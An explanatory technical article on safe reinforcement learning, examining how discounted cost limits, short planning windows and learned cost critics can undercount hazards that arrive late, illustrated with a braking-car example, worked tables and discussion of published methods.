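# Discounted safety costs and hazards beyond the planning horizon in safe reinforcement learning

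## What is a safe reinforcement learning agent asked to limit?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score, which measures harm, and limits the total harm the agent may cause. It is usually applied to robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where a mistake can hurt someone.

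Most algorithms set limits that give later harms less weight than earlier ones, and many agents look only a fixed number of steps ahead. A late hazard can therefore count for too little to change what the agent does now.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two cars approaching a pedestrian. Neither has hit the pedestrian, but one is too close and too fast to stop in time, while the other can still stop if it starts to brake. As an invented example, suppose that a car's top speed is 20 metres per second and that its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. From top speed it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop, which is 40 steps if the controller chooses a pedal position every tenth of a second.

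The state is the information the controller needs at one step, here the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. The action is to accelerate, brake or do neither, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. After every action the agent receives a reward, say for progress along the road, and a nonnegative cost. The cost is 1 for each step the car spends inside a marked strip of road around the pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. States inside the strip are unsafe, and the 40 metres are measured to its edge.

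A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a limit, d. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

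"Expected" means averaged over many episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task. An average can hide episodes with very high costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below the limit of 25 on the simulated robot tasks they study, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

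### Three ways to write the limit

The definition of a CMDP leaves open how to add up the costs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven kinds of safety constraint. For hazards that arrive late, the differences that matter are between these forms (c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps):

- Expected undiscounted total cost: E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d. Every unsafe step counts the same, whenever it comes.
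- Expected discounted total cost: E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d. The cost discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a cost by γ once more.
- Undiscounted failure probability: P(the agent enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode) ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance. Early and late failures count equally, and a long stay in the unsafe region counts no more than a short one.

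These can rank the safety of two policies differently. Suppose a route has a parked van near the start and a pedestrian crossing farther on, each inside a marked strip. Under policy A, the car enters the van's strip at step 10 in 3% of episodes and stays there for four steps. Under policy B, the car stays out of the van's strip but brakes late for the crossing, and in 8% of episodes it enters the crossing's strip at step 60 for one step.

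| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total cost | 0.12 | 0.08 | B |
| Discounted total cost, γ = 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.00014 | B |
| Failure probability | 0.03 | 0.08 | A |

With a limit of 0.05, the undiscounted total rules out both policies, the discounted total admits both, and the failure probability admits only A.

Some of this disagreement comes from how long A stays in the strip, which has nothing to do with discounting. Ending the episode at the first unsafe step, as a crash would, removes this effect. Each failure then adds exactly 1 to the undiscounted total, so that total equals the failure probability, which is 0.03 for A and 0.08 for B. The discounted totals are 0.010 and 0.00014. B fails more than twice as often as A, but its discounted total is about seventy times smaller, only because its failures come later. With γ = 0.995, the discounted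 totals become 0.029 and 0.059, which correctly rank A as safer.

Wachi and colleagues show that when the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. A designer who limits the undiscounted expected cost to 0.05 therefore also limits the probability of failure to 0.05, perhaps more strictly than necessary. This guarantee does not hold when costs are discounted, as policy B shows.

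The three forms admit the same policies when the limit is exactly zero, because non-negative costs with positive weights add up to zero only if every cost is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) relies on this to recast "never visit an unsafe state" as a discounted limit of 0. Most earlier work, according to the same paper, sets the limit above zero, where the choice of form matters.

### Which form researchers use

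The default is to limit the expected total cost, which the textbook definition discounts. The survey's table lists more than twenty works under that heading and four under the failure probability, none of which appears in the shared software libraries it covers. Convenience explains much of this. A discounted cost has the same mathematical form as a discounted reward, so if both use the same γ, an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and otherwise run unchanged. The probability of ever failing does not split into a sum over steps, and Wachi and colleagues call it quite challenging to handle directly.

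The two discount factors can differ. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) use separate factors and remark that practitioners often set the one for cost higher because satisfying the constraint comes first. When the factors differ, the best policy may have to depend on past events as well as the current state.

All three forms appear in work from 2026. *CSPO* (2026) limits the standard discounted sum of costs over an infinite future. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the expected cost accumulated over an episode of fixed length. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts rewards but not harm, constraining the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) present a method that accepts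 either a cumulative cost or a failure probability, and they state that the two are not equivalent. A stricter line of work requires safety at every step instead of limiting a total. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) does this because a limit on the total can hold even when individual trajectories violate the safety requirement.

The cost a paper defines can differ from the cost it measures in its experiments. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) defines its constraint with a discount, but its experiments use the undiscounted cost of each episode, which is possible because the episodes are finite. In the algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the learned estimates of future cost are trained on discounted targets, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs over up to 1,000 steps. A "cost limit 25" in a results table may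 therefore refer to a different quantity from the one the agent estimated.

### Looking ahead: the planning window and the cost critic

An agent with a model of its surroundings, meaning anything that predicts the next state from the current state and action, can simulate the consequences of its actions before it acts. The planning window, H, is the number of future steps it simulates explicitly. The highway controller in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) plans in the usual way. At every step it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over the window, applies only the first action, then measures the traffic again and repeats the search.

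Replanning corrects prediction errors as new observations arrive. It also moves the planning window along with the vehicle, so a pedestrian who is out of range now will come into range later. Whether this happens soon enough depends on how long the vehicle takes to stop.

Something has to stand in for everything after the window. Often it is a cost critic, a learned estimate of the cost still to come from a given state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines it as the expected discounted sum of future costs under the current policy, learned beside a similar critic for reward. The planner adds the critic's value at the last simulated state, s_H, to the costs inside the window:

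c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·c_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

Here V is the critic. Some planners that maximise reward also use a value estimate at the end of the planning window. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one, TD-MPC2, which uses this estimate to avoid long simulations, where model errors accumulate. PETS, an older planner, has no such estimate, so it can account for distant rewards only by lengthening its window.

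The estimate can make a large difference. The simulated truck of Hamze and colleagues collided in 86 of 100 episodes when it planned over one step with no final term, and in none when a trained network supplied that term. (Their "cost" also includes penalties for speed deviations, acceleration and lane changes, so it measures more than harm.) Leaving aside hard constraints, if V were exactly the lowest cost achievable from s_H on, and every part of the calculation used the same γ, a plan over one step would pick the same action as a plan over an infinite future. Nobody has an exact estimate for a busy motorway, and Hamze and colleagues say that theirs is an approximation.

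Critics also differ in which policy's cost they predict. The textbook critic predicts the cost if the agent keeps following its current policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead train a critic to predict the lowest discounted cost that any policy could still achieve after a given action. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the strip, even that lowest cost is above zero, because no combination of braking and accelerating can keep the car out of the strip.

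### Irrecoverable states and the failure delay

That car is in an irrecoverable state, which Thomas and colleagues define as a state that is not itself unsafe but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to an unsafe one. The car's cost is 0 until it reaches the strip. The engineer only has to specify which states are unsafe, and the agent has to use its model of how the system moves to work out which others are irrecoverable.

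The failure delay, H*, is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the harm itself. For the car it is about 40 steps, because a car at top speed just under 40 metres from the strip will still enter it under full braking, but only after nearly 4 seconds. Thomas and colleagues assume that such a maximum exists, which excludes systems where disaster is certain but may take arbitrarily long to arrive. They also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Under these assumptions, a planner with a perfect model and a window of at least H* steps can predict the harm while the car can still avoid it. Thomas and colleagues then derive how large the penalty for harm must be to keep the agent away.

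The planner feeds each prediction back into the model to obtain the next one, so errors compound and predictions near the end of a long window may be badly wrong. H* is also usually unknown, so the engineer has to guess at a window long enough to cover the delay and short enough to keep the predictions reliable.

### Why discount, and how far the discount reaches

Designers discount costs for three practical reasons. First, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, but with a discount factor γ below 1 the sum is finite, at 1/(1−γ). Second, discounting helps the agent learn its cost estimates. Agents commonly train their critics with the Bellman update, which repeatedly replaces the estimate for a state with the immediate cost plus γ times the estimate for the next state. When γ is below 1, each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates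 converge. Third, predictions can get worse with distance. Hamze and colleagues discount the later steps of their truck's plan because measurement noise and modelling error grow with distance, so the predicted costs of those steps rest on weaker evidence. This leaves open whether weak evidence about a distant harm is a good reason to care less about it.

The quantity 1/(1−γ), usually called the effective horizon, is also a rough measure of how far into the future a discounted sum gives costs substantial weight. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. There is no cut-off at the effective horizon, since a cost exactly that far away still has a weight of about 0.35 to 0.37 for the values of γ below, and the weights keep falling smoothly after that.

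| Cost discount factor γ | Effective horizon | In the car's time | Weight of a cost 40 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 second | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 seconds | 0.67 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 20 seconds | 0.82 |

These values are close together, but the last column varies by a factor of more than fifty. The effective horizon is measured in steps, not seconds. If an engineer makes the controller choose actions ten times as often and leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon shrinks from 10 seconds to 1, while the car still needs 4 seconds to stop.

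## How does discounting inside the planning window shrink hazards beyond it?

As set out earlier, a planner with a cost critic V gives each candidate plan the score

P = Σ γ^t·c_t (for t from 0 to H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

and admits the plan if P is no larger than the limit d. A designer who wants a late accident to count as much as an early one would instead compare d with the undiscounted total

U = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

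where the sum runs to the end of the episode. The gap U − P is the harm that the planner leaves out.

### Four sources of missing harm

Write A for the undiscounted cost after the window, c_H + c_(H+1) + c_(H+2) + …, and B for the same costs discounted from the end of the window, c_H + γc_(H+1) + γ²c_(H+2) + …. A critic of the usual kind learns to predict B. Adding and subtracting γ^H·A and γ^H·B gives the following identity, which is a derivation from the two definitions and not a result taken from a paper:

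U − P = Σ (1−γ^t)·c_t + (1−γ^H)·A + γ^H·(A−B) + γ^H·(B−V(s_H))

In order, the terms on the right are:

- Reduced weights inside the window. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 10 counts as 0.904, so 0.096 goes missing.
- The factor γ^H on everything after the window. The planner applies it to the critic's whole estimate, however good that estimate is.
- Discounting within the critic. The critic has already given less weight to costs that come long after the window ends.
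- Critic error, the difference between the discounted cost that will really follow and the critic's estimate of it.

Costs are never negative, so the first three terms can only make a plan look safer than it is. Critic error can go either way, and a critic that overestimates may hide some of the effect of discounting. When outcomes are random, the identity holds for averages. It also holds only if the simulated states are the ones the agent would really reach. A model that predicts the wrong states adds an error that no choice of γ can remove.

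The critic can have its own discount factor. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) run LAMBDA, an earlier agent that learns from simulated 15-step sequences, with discount factors of 0.995 for cost and 0.99 for reward. If a planner discounts by γ within its H-step window and its critic uses a different factor, γ_V, a harm k steps past the window has weight γ^H·γ_V^k.

### Planning without a critic

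Without a critic, V is 0 and the last three terms add up to A. Every cost after the window disappears, whatever the value of γ.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a small example in which a robot on a grid looks two squares ahead. A conveyor belt ends in acid, so its squares are irrecoverable states, but the acid is still out of range when the robot steps on. If a critic learns that these squares lead to a high cost, the robot can avoid them while still looking only two squares ahead.

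A planner can have a cost critic and still leave out costs beyond its planning window. SafeDreamer, the agent that Huang and colleagues built, plans over 15 steps of a learned model with γ = 0.997. Its basic planner leaves the cost critic out of the safety check so that the critic's errors don't affect the result. The check adds up the discounted costs in the window, divides the sum by 15, multiplies it by the episode length and compares the result with the limit. This in effect projects the next 15 steps onto the rest of the episode. In a 1,000-step episode, a single unsafe step at the end of the window scores about 64, against the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues use for tasks with camera input. The same event one step later scores 0. Discounting has almost nothing to do with this difference, because the weight at the end of the window is still about 0.96.

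Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the basic planner may fail when a hazard takes more than 15 steps to foresee, so they built a second version. To choose among the plans that pass the check, it uses reward minus a multiple of predicted cost, including the critic's estimate, rather than reward alone. The second version behaved more cautiously on a task with many obstacles.

Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that had no critic but ran its 15 steps in the true simulator, so its predictions contained no model error. It still struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles, which they blame on the short window and the missing critic. The result is good evidence that model error was not the cause, but weaker evidence for their explanation. Because simulation is slow, they let this planner sample only 150 candidate plans per round, compared with 500 for SafeDreamer, so a poor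 search may have caused some of the accidents.

Dropping later costs does no harm if the hazard enters the planning window while the agent can still avoid it. The simulated truck of Hamze and colleagues usually crashed when it planned over one step with no final term, but it never crashed with a two-step window. The extra step let the planner evaluate what would happen if the truck did not slow down.

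### A perfect critic still loses weight

If the critic has no error and does not discount, then V(s_H) = A and the last two terms of the identity are zero, but the planner still multiplies A by γ^H.

The car from the earlier example is travelling at its top speed of 20 metres per second and is 60 metres from the strip around the pedestrian. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the strip. One candidate plan holds that speed for a window of 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The plan ends 30 metres from the strip, where even full braking cannot keep the car out. If the episode ends when the car enters the strip, the later cost is certain to be 1, so the perfect critic outputs 1.

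The table gives this plan's score, calculated from the formula for P. Instead of the perfect critic, the last column uses one that is also exact but discounts by the same γ as the planner. Under full braking from 30 metres, the car enters the strip about 20 steps after the window ends, so the score in that column is γ^35.

| γ | Score with an undiscounted critic (γ^15) | Accepted under a limit of 0.25? | Score with a critic that discounts |
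|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.206 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.860 | No | 0.703 |
| 0.995 | 0.928 | No | 0.839 |

With γ = 0.9, the planner accepts a plan whose true cost is four times the limit, even though its critic predicted the harm exactly.

Replanning does not solve the problem. One step later, the car is 58 metres from the strip, and holding speed for another 15 steps again ends in an irrecoverable state and scores 0.206. If holding speed earns the most reward, the planner chooses it every time. The score starts to rise only when the strip comes inside the planning window, at about 30 metres, which is half a second after the car's last chance to stop.

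A discount factor of 0.9 is low, though, and recent agents with 15-step windows use values much closer to 1. LAMBDA's 0.995 gives a γ^15 of 0.928, SafeDreamer's 0.997 gives 0.956, and Goodall and Belardinelli's 0.999 gives 0.985. An error of 7% or less changes the decision only for plans close to the limit. If all the cost comes after the window and the critic is perfect, a nominal limit of 0.25 allows true costs of up to 0.25/γ^15, which is 0.27 at γ = 0.995, 0.29 at γ = 0.99 and 1.21 at γ = 0.9. The size of the effect depends on the length of the window relative to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). A 15-step window is much shorter than the 200-step horizon at γ = 0.995 but longer than the 10-step horizon at γ = 0.9.

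The planner's designer can leave the factor out. Goodall and Belardinelli discount the simulated steps but add the critic's estimate at full weight. At their γ of 0.999, this raises the critic's contribution by about 1.4%; at 0.9, the increase would be more than fourfold. Their critic still discounts internally, and they compare the sum with a threshold scaled down for a 30-step look-ahead. They also use the smaller of two critics' estimates to curb overestimation and the excessive caution that comes with it. This also makes critic error less likely to offset the discounting.

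Under a limit of exactly zero, as in *SB-TRPO*, the shrinkage makes no difference. A zero limit doesn't protect a planner with no critic, however, because that planner gives costs beyond its planning window a weight of zero. Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2 instead of zero for their camera tasks because their trained models can predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, and a planner with a limit of zero might then reject every plan.

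### Discounting within the critic

For hazards far beyond the window, the critic's own discounting can reduce the expected cost much more than the factor γ^H does. Suppose a plan leads to a harm of cost 1 at step 100 with probability 0.25, γ is 0.99, and the limit is 0.1. The undiscounted expected cost is 0.25, which is 2.5 times the limit. If the critic is exact but discounts by the same γ, the planner's score is 0.25 × 0.99^100, or about 0.092, so the plan passes.

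By the identity, with a 15-step window, about 0.035 of the missing 0.158 comes from the factor γ^15 on the critic's estimate. The rest, more than three quarters, comes from discounting within the critic. An exact critic with no discounting would raise the score to 0.215, and the planner would reject the plan. Changing the critic is therefore enough here, though it was not for the car at γ = 0.9.

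The next table repeats the calculation for three windows. The 101-step window is the shortest that contains step 100, because steps are numbered from 0.

| Window | No critic | Exact critic with γ = 0.99 | Exact undiscounted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 0 | 0.092 | 0.215 |
| 50 steps | 0 | 0.092 | 0.151 |
| 101 steps | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

The true figure is 0.25 throughout.

### What a longer window repairs

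A longer window helps the planner that has no critic only if it is long enough to include the harm, and the score then rises only to the harm's discounted value. It doesn't help the planner whose critic discounts by the same γ, because the harm has weight γ^100 whether the critic estimates it or the planner simulates it.

With an undiscounted critic, a longer window gives hazards beyond it even less weight. The planner weights a cost at step t by γ^t inside the window and by γ^H anywhere after it. The minimum weight for any harm is therefore γ^H, which falls as the window gets longer. In the example, the planner rejects the plan with any window up to 91 steps and accepts it with any longer window, so extending the window past 91 steps as a precaution would make the agent less safe.

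When a planner that discounts costs uses an undiscounted critic, the resulting score is neither the discounted total nor the undiscounted one. If the goal is to measure undiscounted harm, this combination is still better than using a discounted critic, because it scores harm beyond the window closer to its true value. Setting γ to 1 inside the window as well would remove both the mismatch and the remaining shrinkage.

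A longer window reduces the influence of critic error. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by planning H steps ahead with an imperfect critic. With a perfect model and a perfect search, the loss is at most 2γ^H/(1−γ^H) times the critic's largest error. At γ = 0.99, this multiplier is about 12 for a 15-step window, compared with 198 for an agent that relies on the critic after a single step. However, the bound applies to discounted reward, and the factor γ^H shrinks the critic's correct predictions of harm as much as its mistakes, so the bound does not show that the agent handles late harms well.

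A longer window makes the agent rely more on its model. The same bound contains a further term for model error when the agent plans over several steps. Errors compound over a long window, and Thomas and colleagues add that the predictions can drift outside the range of situations the model was trained on. Hamze and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced their trained final term with a simulation of a fixed driving rule, run for 10 or 20 steps past the end of the window. Under noisy observations, the 20-step simulation produced more crashes than the 10-step one at every window length they tried, for example 3% of episodes instead of none with a two-step window. With 100 episodes per setting, some of these differences amount to one or two crashes, but they are all in the same direction. Hamze and colleagues attribute the result to a growing mismatch between the simulated traffic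 and the real behaviour of the surrounding vehicles.

Discounting still applies even when the planning window is infinite and the model is perfect. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0 and can move one position left or right. Each move from position x costs x + 1, and the costs stop when the agent reaches position 5. Cost here means an expense such as time or energy, but the arithmetic is the same for harm. Without discounting, walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while pushing against the left-hand wall costs 1 per step forever, so the total is infinite.

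With γ = 0.9, however, the endless series adds up to only 10 and the walk to about 11.4, so the optimal discounted policy is to stay at the wall. Georgiev and colleagues concede that a careful choice of discount factor could avoid the problem, and in this example any value from 0.92 upwards avoids it. They still regard discounting as a heuristic, and they prove that whenever an agent can either reach its goal or circle, some combination of costs and discount factor makes circling forever optimal.

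## Under which conditions does the agent choose the unsafe action?

Discounting leads to an unsafe choice only if the unsafe action offers more reward and the discounted harm is too small to prevent that choice. How small it must be depends on how the agent uses its estimate of harm. Some agents subtract a penalty from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh the harm. Others reject every action whose estimated cost exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the reward.

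### Agents that subtract a penalty

Thomas and colleagues have the agent stay in any unsafe state it enters and receive a reward of −C at every step from then on. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step. An action is unsafe if it leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. The aim is to find a C large enough that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one.

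The answer depends on the failure delay H*, the longest possible time between entering an irrecoverable state and the harm. Lemma 3.1 of Thomas and colleagues states that an agent with exact values prefers safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The proof compares the best conceivable result of an unsafe action with the worst conceivable result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max per step until the harm arrives, and then it receives −C forever. It does best if the harm takes as long as possible, which gives a discounted total of at most

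[r_max·(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid unsafe states forever. It earns at least r_min at every step, so its total is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better if this minimum exceeds the total above, and solving that inequality for C gives the lemma.

Moving r_max to the left side of the condition gives C + r_max > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H*. The left side is the drop from the best reward to the penalty, which must exceed the range of rewards divided by γ^H*, the discount weight after the delay. Each extra step of delay multiplies the required drop by 1/γ, so the drop doubles about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and about every 7 steps at γ = 0.9.

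The table shows the smallest sufficient C when rewards run from 0 to 1.

| γ | H* = 10 | H* = 50 | H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 193 | 37,648 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 1.73 |
| 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

A penalty as small as 0.11 can deter the agent because it applies at every step forever. The discounted sum of a penalty C repeated forever is C/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 this is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of harm. A designer who ends the episode at the first unsafe step and applies 0.11 only once would therefore set the penalty a hundred times too low. At γ = 0.9 and H* = 50, the equivalent single penalty is about 1,930.

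The proof has a small off-by-one error. The definition counts H* from the irrecoverable state, but the agent takes the unsafe action one step before reaching that state. The harm can therefore come H* + 1 steps after the action, so the exponent should be H* + 1. This correction raises 0.11 to 0.12 and 193 to 215. It matters little at high γ, and a designer who adds a margin to H* will already account for the extra step.

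The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent whose C falls short of it may still behave safely. Suppose the safe action lets the agent earn 0.8 per step instead of 0. Putting 0.8 in place of r_min lowers the required C at γ = 0.9 and H* = 50 from 193 to about 38. At γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the agent needs no penalty, because losing all later reward is enough to deter it. Without knowing more about the task, though, a designer can't set C much lower than the bound. If the unsafe route yields r_max until the last moment and the only safe route yields r_min, a smaller penalty makes the unsafe route optimal.

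The designer also has to know or guess H*. The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built updates C during training from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far, but it can't observe the failure delay in the same way. If a designer assumes 10 steps and the true delay is 40, as for the car in the earlier example, the penalty at γ = 0.99 is 0.11, while the bound requires 0.49. The shortfall is much larger at γ = 0.9, where the penalty is 1.87 and the bound requires 67.

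### Agents that apply a fixed limit

Designers can always raise a penalty to offset the discount. They can't do this for an agent with a fixed limit on discounted cost, because a single certain harm of cost 1 that is k steps away adds at most γ^k to the total compared with the limit.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) describes an agent with a task policy that pursues reward and a recovery policy that tries to reduce risk. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint after taking the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action for that step. The paper's stated goal is to limit this risk at the start of an episode, but the algorithm applies the same threshold afresh to every state and action, which has different effects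 from carrying a limit through the episode.

The effect of the discount on such a check follows directly from the definitions. Suppose an action leads to harm with probability p after k steps, and the harm ends the episode. An exact critic gives the action a score of p·γ^k, and the agent accepts it if this is no more than the limit d. Solving for k shows that the action passes whenever

k ≥ ln(p/d) / (−ln γ)

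The right side is the critical delay. If the harm is certain (p = 1), the limit is 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the critical delay is about 229 steps. The agent therefore accepts an action that is certain to cause harm 230 steps later, although the limit was meant to allow only a 10% risk.

| γ | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 steps | 15 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 160 steps | 69 steps |
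| 0.995 | 459 steps | 321 steps | 138 steps |

All these figures use a limit of 0.1. If p is 0.1 or less, the agent accepts the action at any distance, as the designer intended. The critical delay shrinks as p falls toward the limit, so the agent accepts an action at the shortest delays when its harm is only slightly more likely than the designer allows.

An agent that accepts an action leading to a distant harm may still avoid that harm later. The harm's score rises as it gets closer, and once the delay falls below the critical value, the agent starts to reject actions that lead to it. The agent fails to avoid the harm when it becomes unavoidable while still more than the critical delay away.

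The delay also depends on which policy the critic evaluates. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 2 metres per step and needs 40 metres to stop. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.1, if the critic evaluates a policy that holds this speed, the score passes the limit when the car is 42 metres, or 21 steps, from the strip. The car then brakes and stops with 2 metres to spare.

The critic can instead predict the lowest discounted cost that the car could still achieve, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do, by assuming full braking from the next step on. At 40 metres, holding speed for one more step makes the collision unavoidable, but a braking car takes about 32 steps to reach the strip. This delay reduces the predicted cost to 0.9^32, or 0.034, which is below the limit of 0.1, so the action is allowed. The predicted cost doesn't exceed 0.1 until the car is 32 metres away, which is 8 metres too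 late.

The critic in Recovery RL evaluates the combined policy, including the recovery actions, so its estimates carry the same risk when recovery delays a violation without preventing it. At γ = 0.99 the problem disappears for the car, because the braking critic's score for the fatal step is 0.72, far above the limit.

A designer who knows the failure delay can solve the formula for γ. The agent rejects harm that is certain to occur up to H* steps away only if γ exceeds d^(1/H*), which is 0.944 for a 40-step delay and a limit d of 0.1. If the harm instead has probability p, γ has to exceed (d/p)^(1/H*), which is 0.983 for p = 0.2 with the same delay and limit.

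Researchers don't necessarily choose the discount factor and threshold with the failure delay in mind. For its Recovery RL baseline, *LS3* (2021), a paper on robot control from camera images, reports the best-performing run from three or four combinations of the two for each simulated task. For the navigation task, that run had a cost discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.8. By the formula, the critical delay for certain harm is between 4 and 5 steps, so an exact critic would let through a certain violation five steps ahead. Regardless of discounting, it would also let through any violation with a probability of 0.8 or less, however close. These settings can still work if the agent can stop or turn within four steps, but they would be useless for the car.

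### When discounting does no harm

Short failure delays are the most common case. If harm always follows within 10 steps of the unsafe action and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the harm keeps at least 90% of its weight. An agent with a discounted cost limit of 0.1 then rejects any action whose probability of harm is above about 0.11. Whether a delay is short depends on γ, since harm 10 steps away keeps only 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9.

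As before, a limit of exactly zero removes the problem if evaluation is exact, because the critical delay is then infinite. With a small positive limit the delay is still finite, and cutting the limit by a factor of ten adds only 229 steps to it at γ = 0.99 and 22 steps at γ = 0.9.

With a limit of zero, the agent rejects even an action with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, so in a random environment it may have no acceptable action left. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that combining a zero threshold with an undiscounted critic turns their problem into one of robust control, where the agent has to guard against every possible outcome, however unlikely.

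In a deterministic environment, a plan either succeeds or fails. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use this in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a small "base set" of states in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. For a car, these could be the states where it is standing still outside the strip. They then train a backup policy to bring the system into the base set from as many other states as possible.

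The training signal, called the safe-arrival value, equals β^N if the backup policy reaches the base set in N steps without passing through an unsafe state, and 0 if it never does. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. A car at full speed 60 metres from the strip can brake to a stop in 40 steps, so with β = 0.9 its best value is about 0.015. From 30 metres it can't stop in time, so the value is 0.

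Yun and colleagues prove that, for every β between 0 and 1, the discounted value is positive exactly when the undiscounted value is 1. A designer can therefore tell whether the policy succeeds by checking whether the discounted value is positive. Testing it against a limit of 0.1 would lose this guarantee, because discounting changes the size of the value.

Discounting even helps here, because it gives earlier arrival a higher value. Without it, every action that keeps safe arrival possible has a value of 1, so an agent guided by that value alone could put off stopping forever. Yun and colleagues show that the optimal policy under the discounted value cuts the shortest remaining time by one at every step.

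Discounting lowers the safe-arrival value when success comes late, so an agent that required a minimum value would tend to be too cautious. Discounting a cost has the opposite effect because it makes late harm look less serious.

The equivalence does not hold when outcomes are random. Yun and colleagues also interpret the discounted value as the probability that the system reaches the base set before it fails and before a random deadline, which arrives with probability 1 − β at each step. When outcomes are random, the value therefore depends on both how likely the system is to reach the base set and how quickly it gets there.

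Suppose one policy always arrives safely after 40 steps, while another arrives after 10 steps with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the reliable policy scores 0.015 and the reckless one 0.035, so the agent chooses the policy that fails 90% of the time. At β = 0.99, the scores are 0.67 and 0.09, and the agent chooses the reliable policy.

### Why learned critics can still miss the harm

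These exceptions require a critic that can distinguish very small scores from zero. At γ = 0.9, harm that is certain to occur in 40 steps has a score of 0.015, and harm that is certain to occur in 100 steps has a score of 0.00003. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, prove a lower bound on these scores. If harm follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state, an exact safety critic outputs at least γ^(H*−t) at t steps after entry. The bound is lowest at entry, when a warning would be most useful to an agent choosing whether to enter.

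This also affects the penalties in Honari and colleagues' own agent. Besides applying a final penalty that satisfies the bound of Thomas and colleagues, the agent reduces each positive reward in proportion to the critic's estimate of danger, so the reductions begin before an accident happens. But if the estimate is only 0.015 when the agent enters the irrecoverable region, the reduction is 1.5% of the reward times a weighting factor λ. Honari and colleagues derive a condition on how large λ must be for the agent to prefer safe actions, and a small γ^H* makes that condition harder to meet.

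Training makes small scores even harder to preserve. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic network by minimising half the squared difference between its output and a target. If the network outputs 0 in a state whose correct score is 0.015, the loss is about 0.0001. If the correct score is 0.9, the same output gives a loss of about 0.4, several thousand times larger. A network of limited size, trained on limited data, will therefore tend to fit the states just before harm and output zero in earlier states, where the correct score is small.

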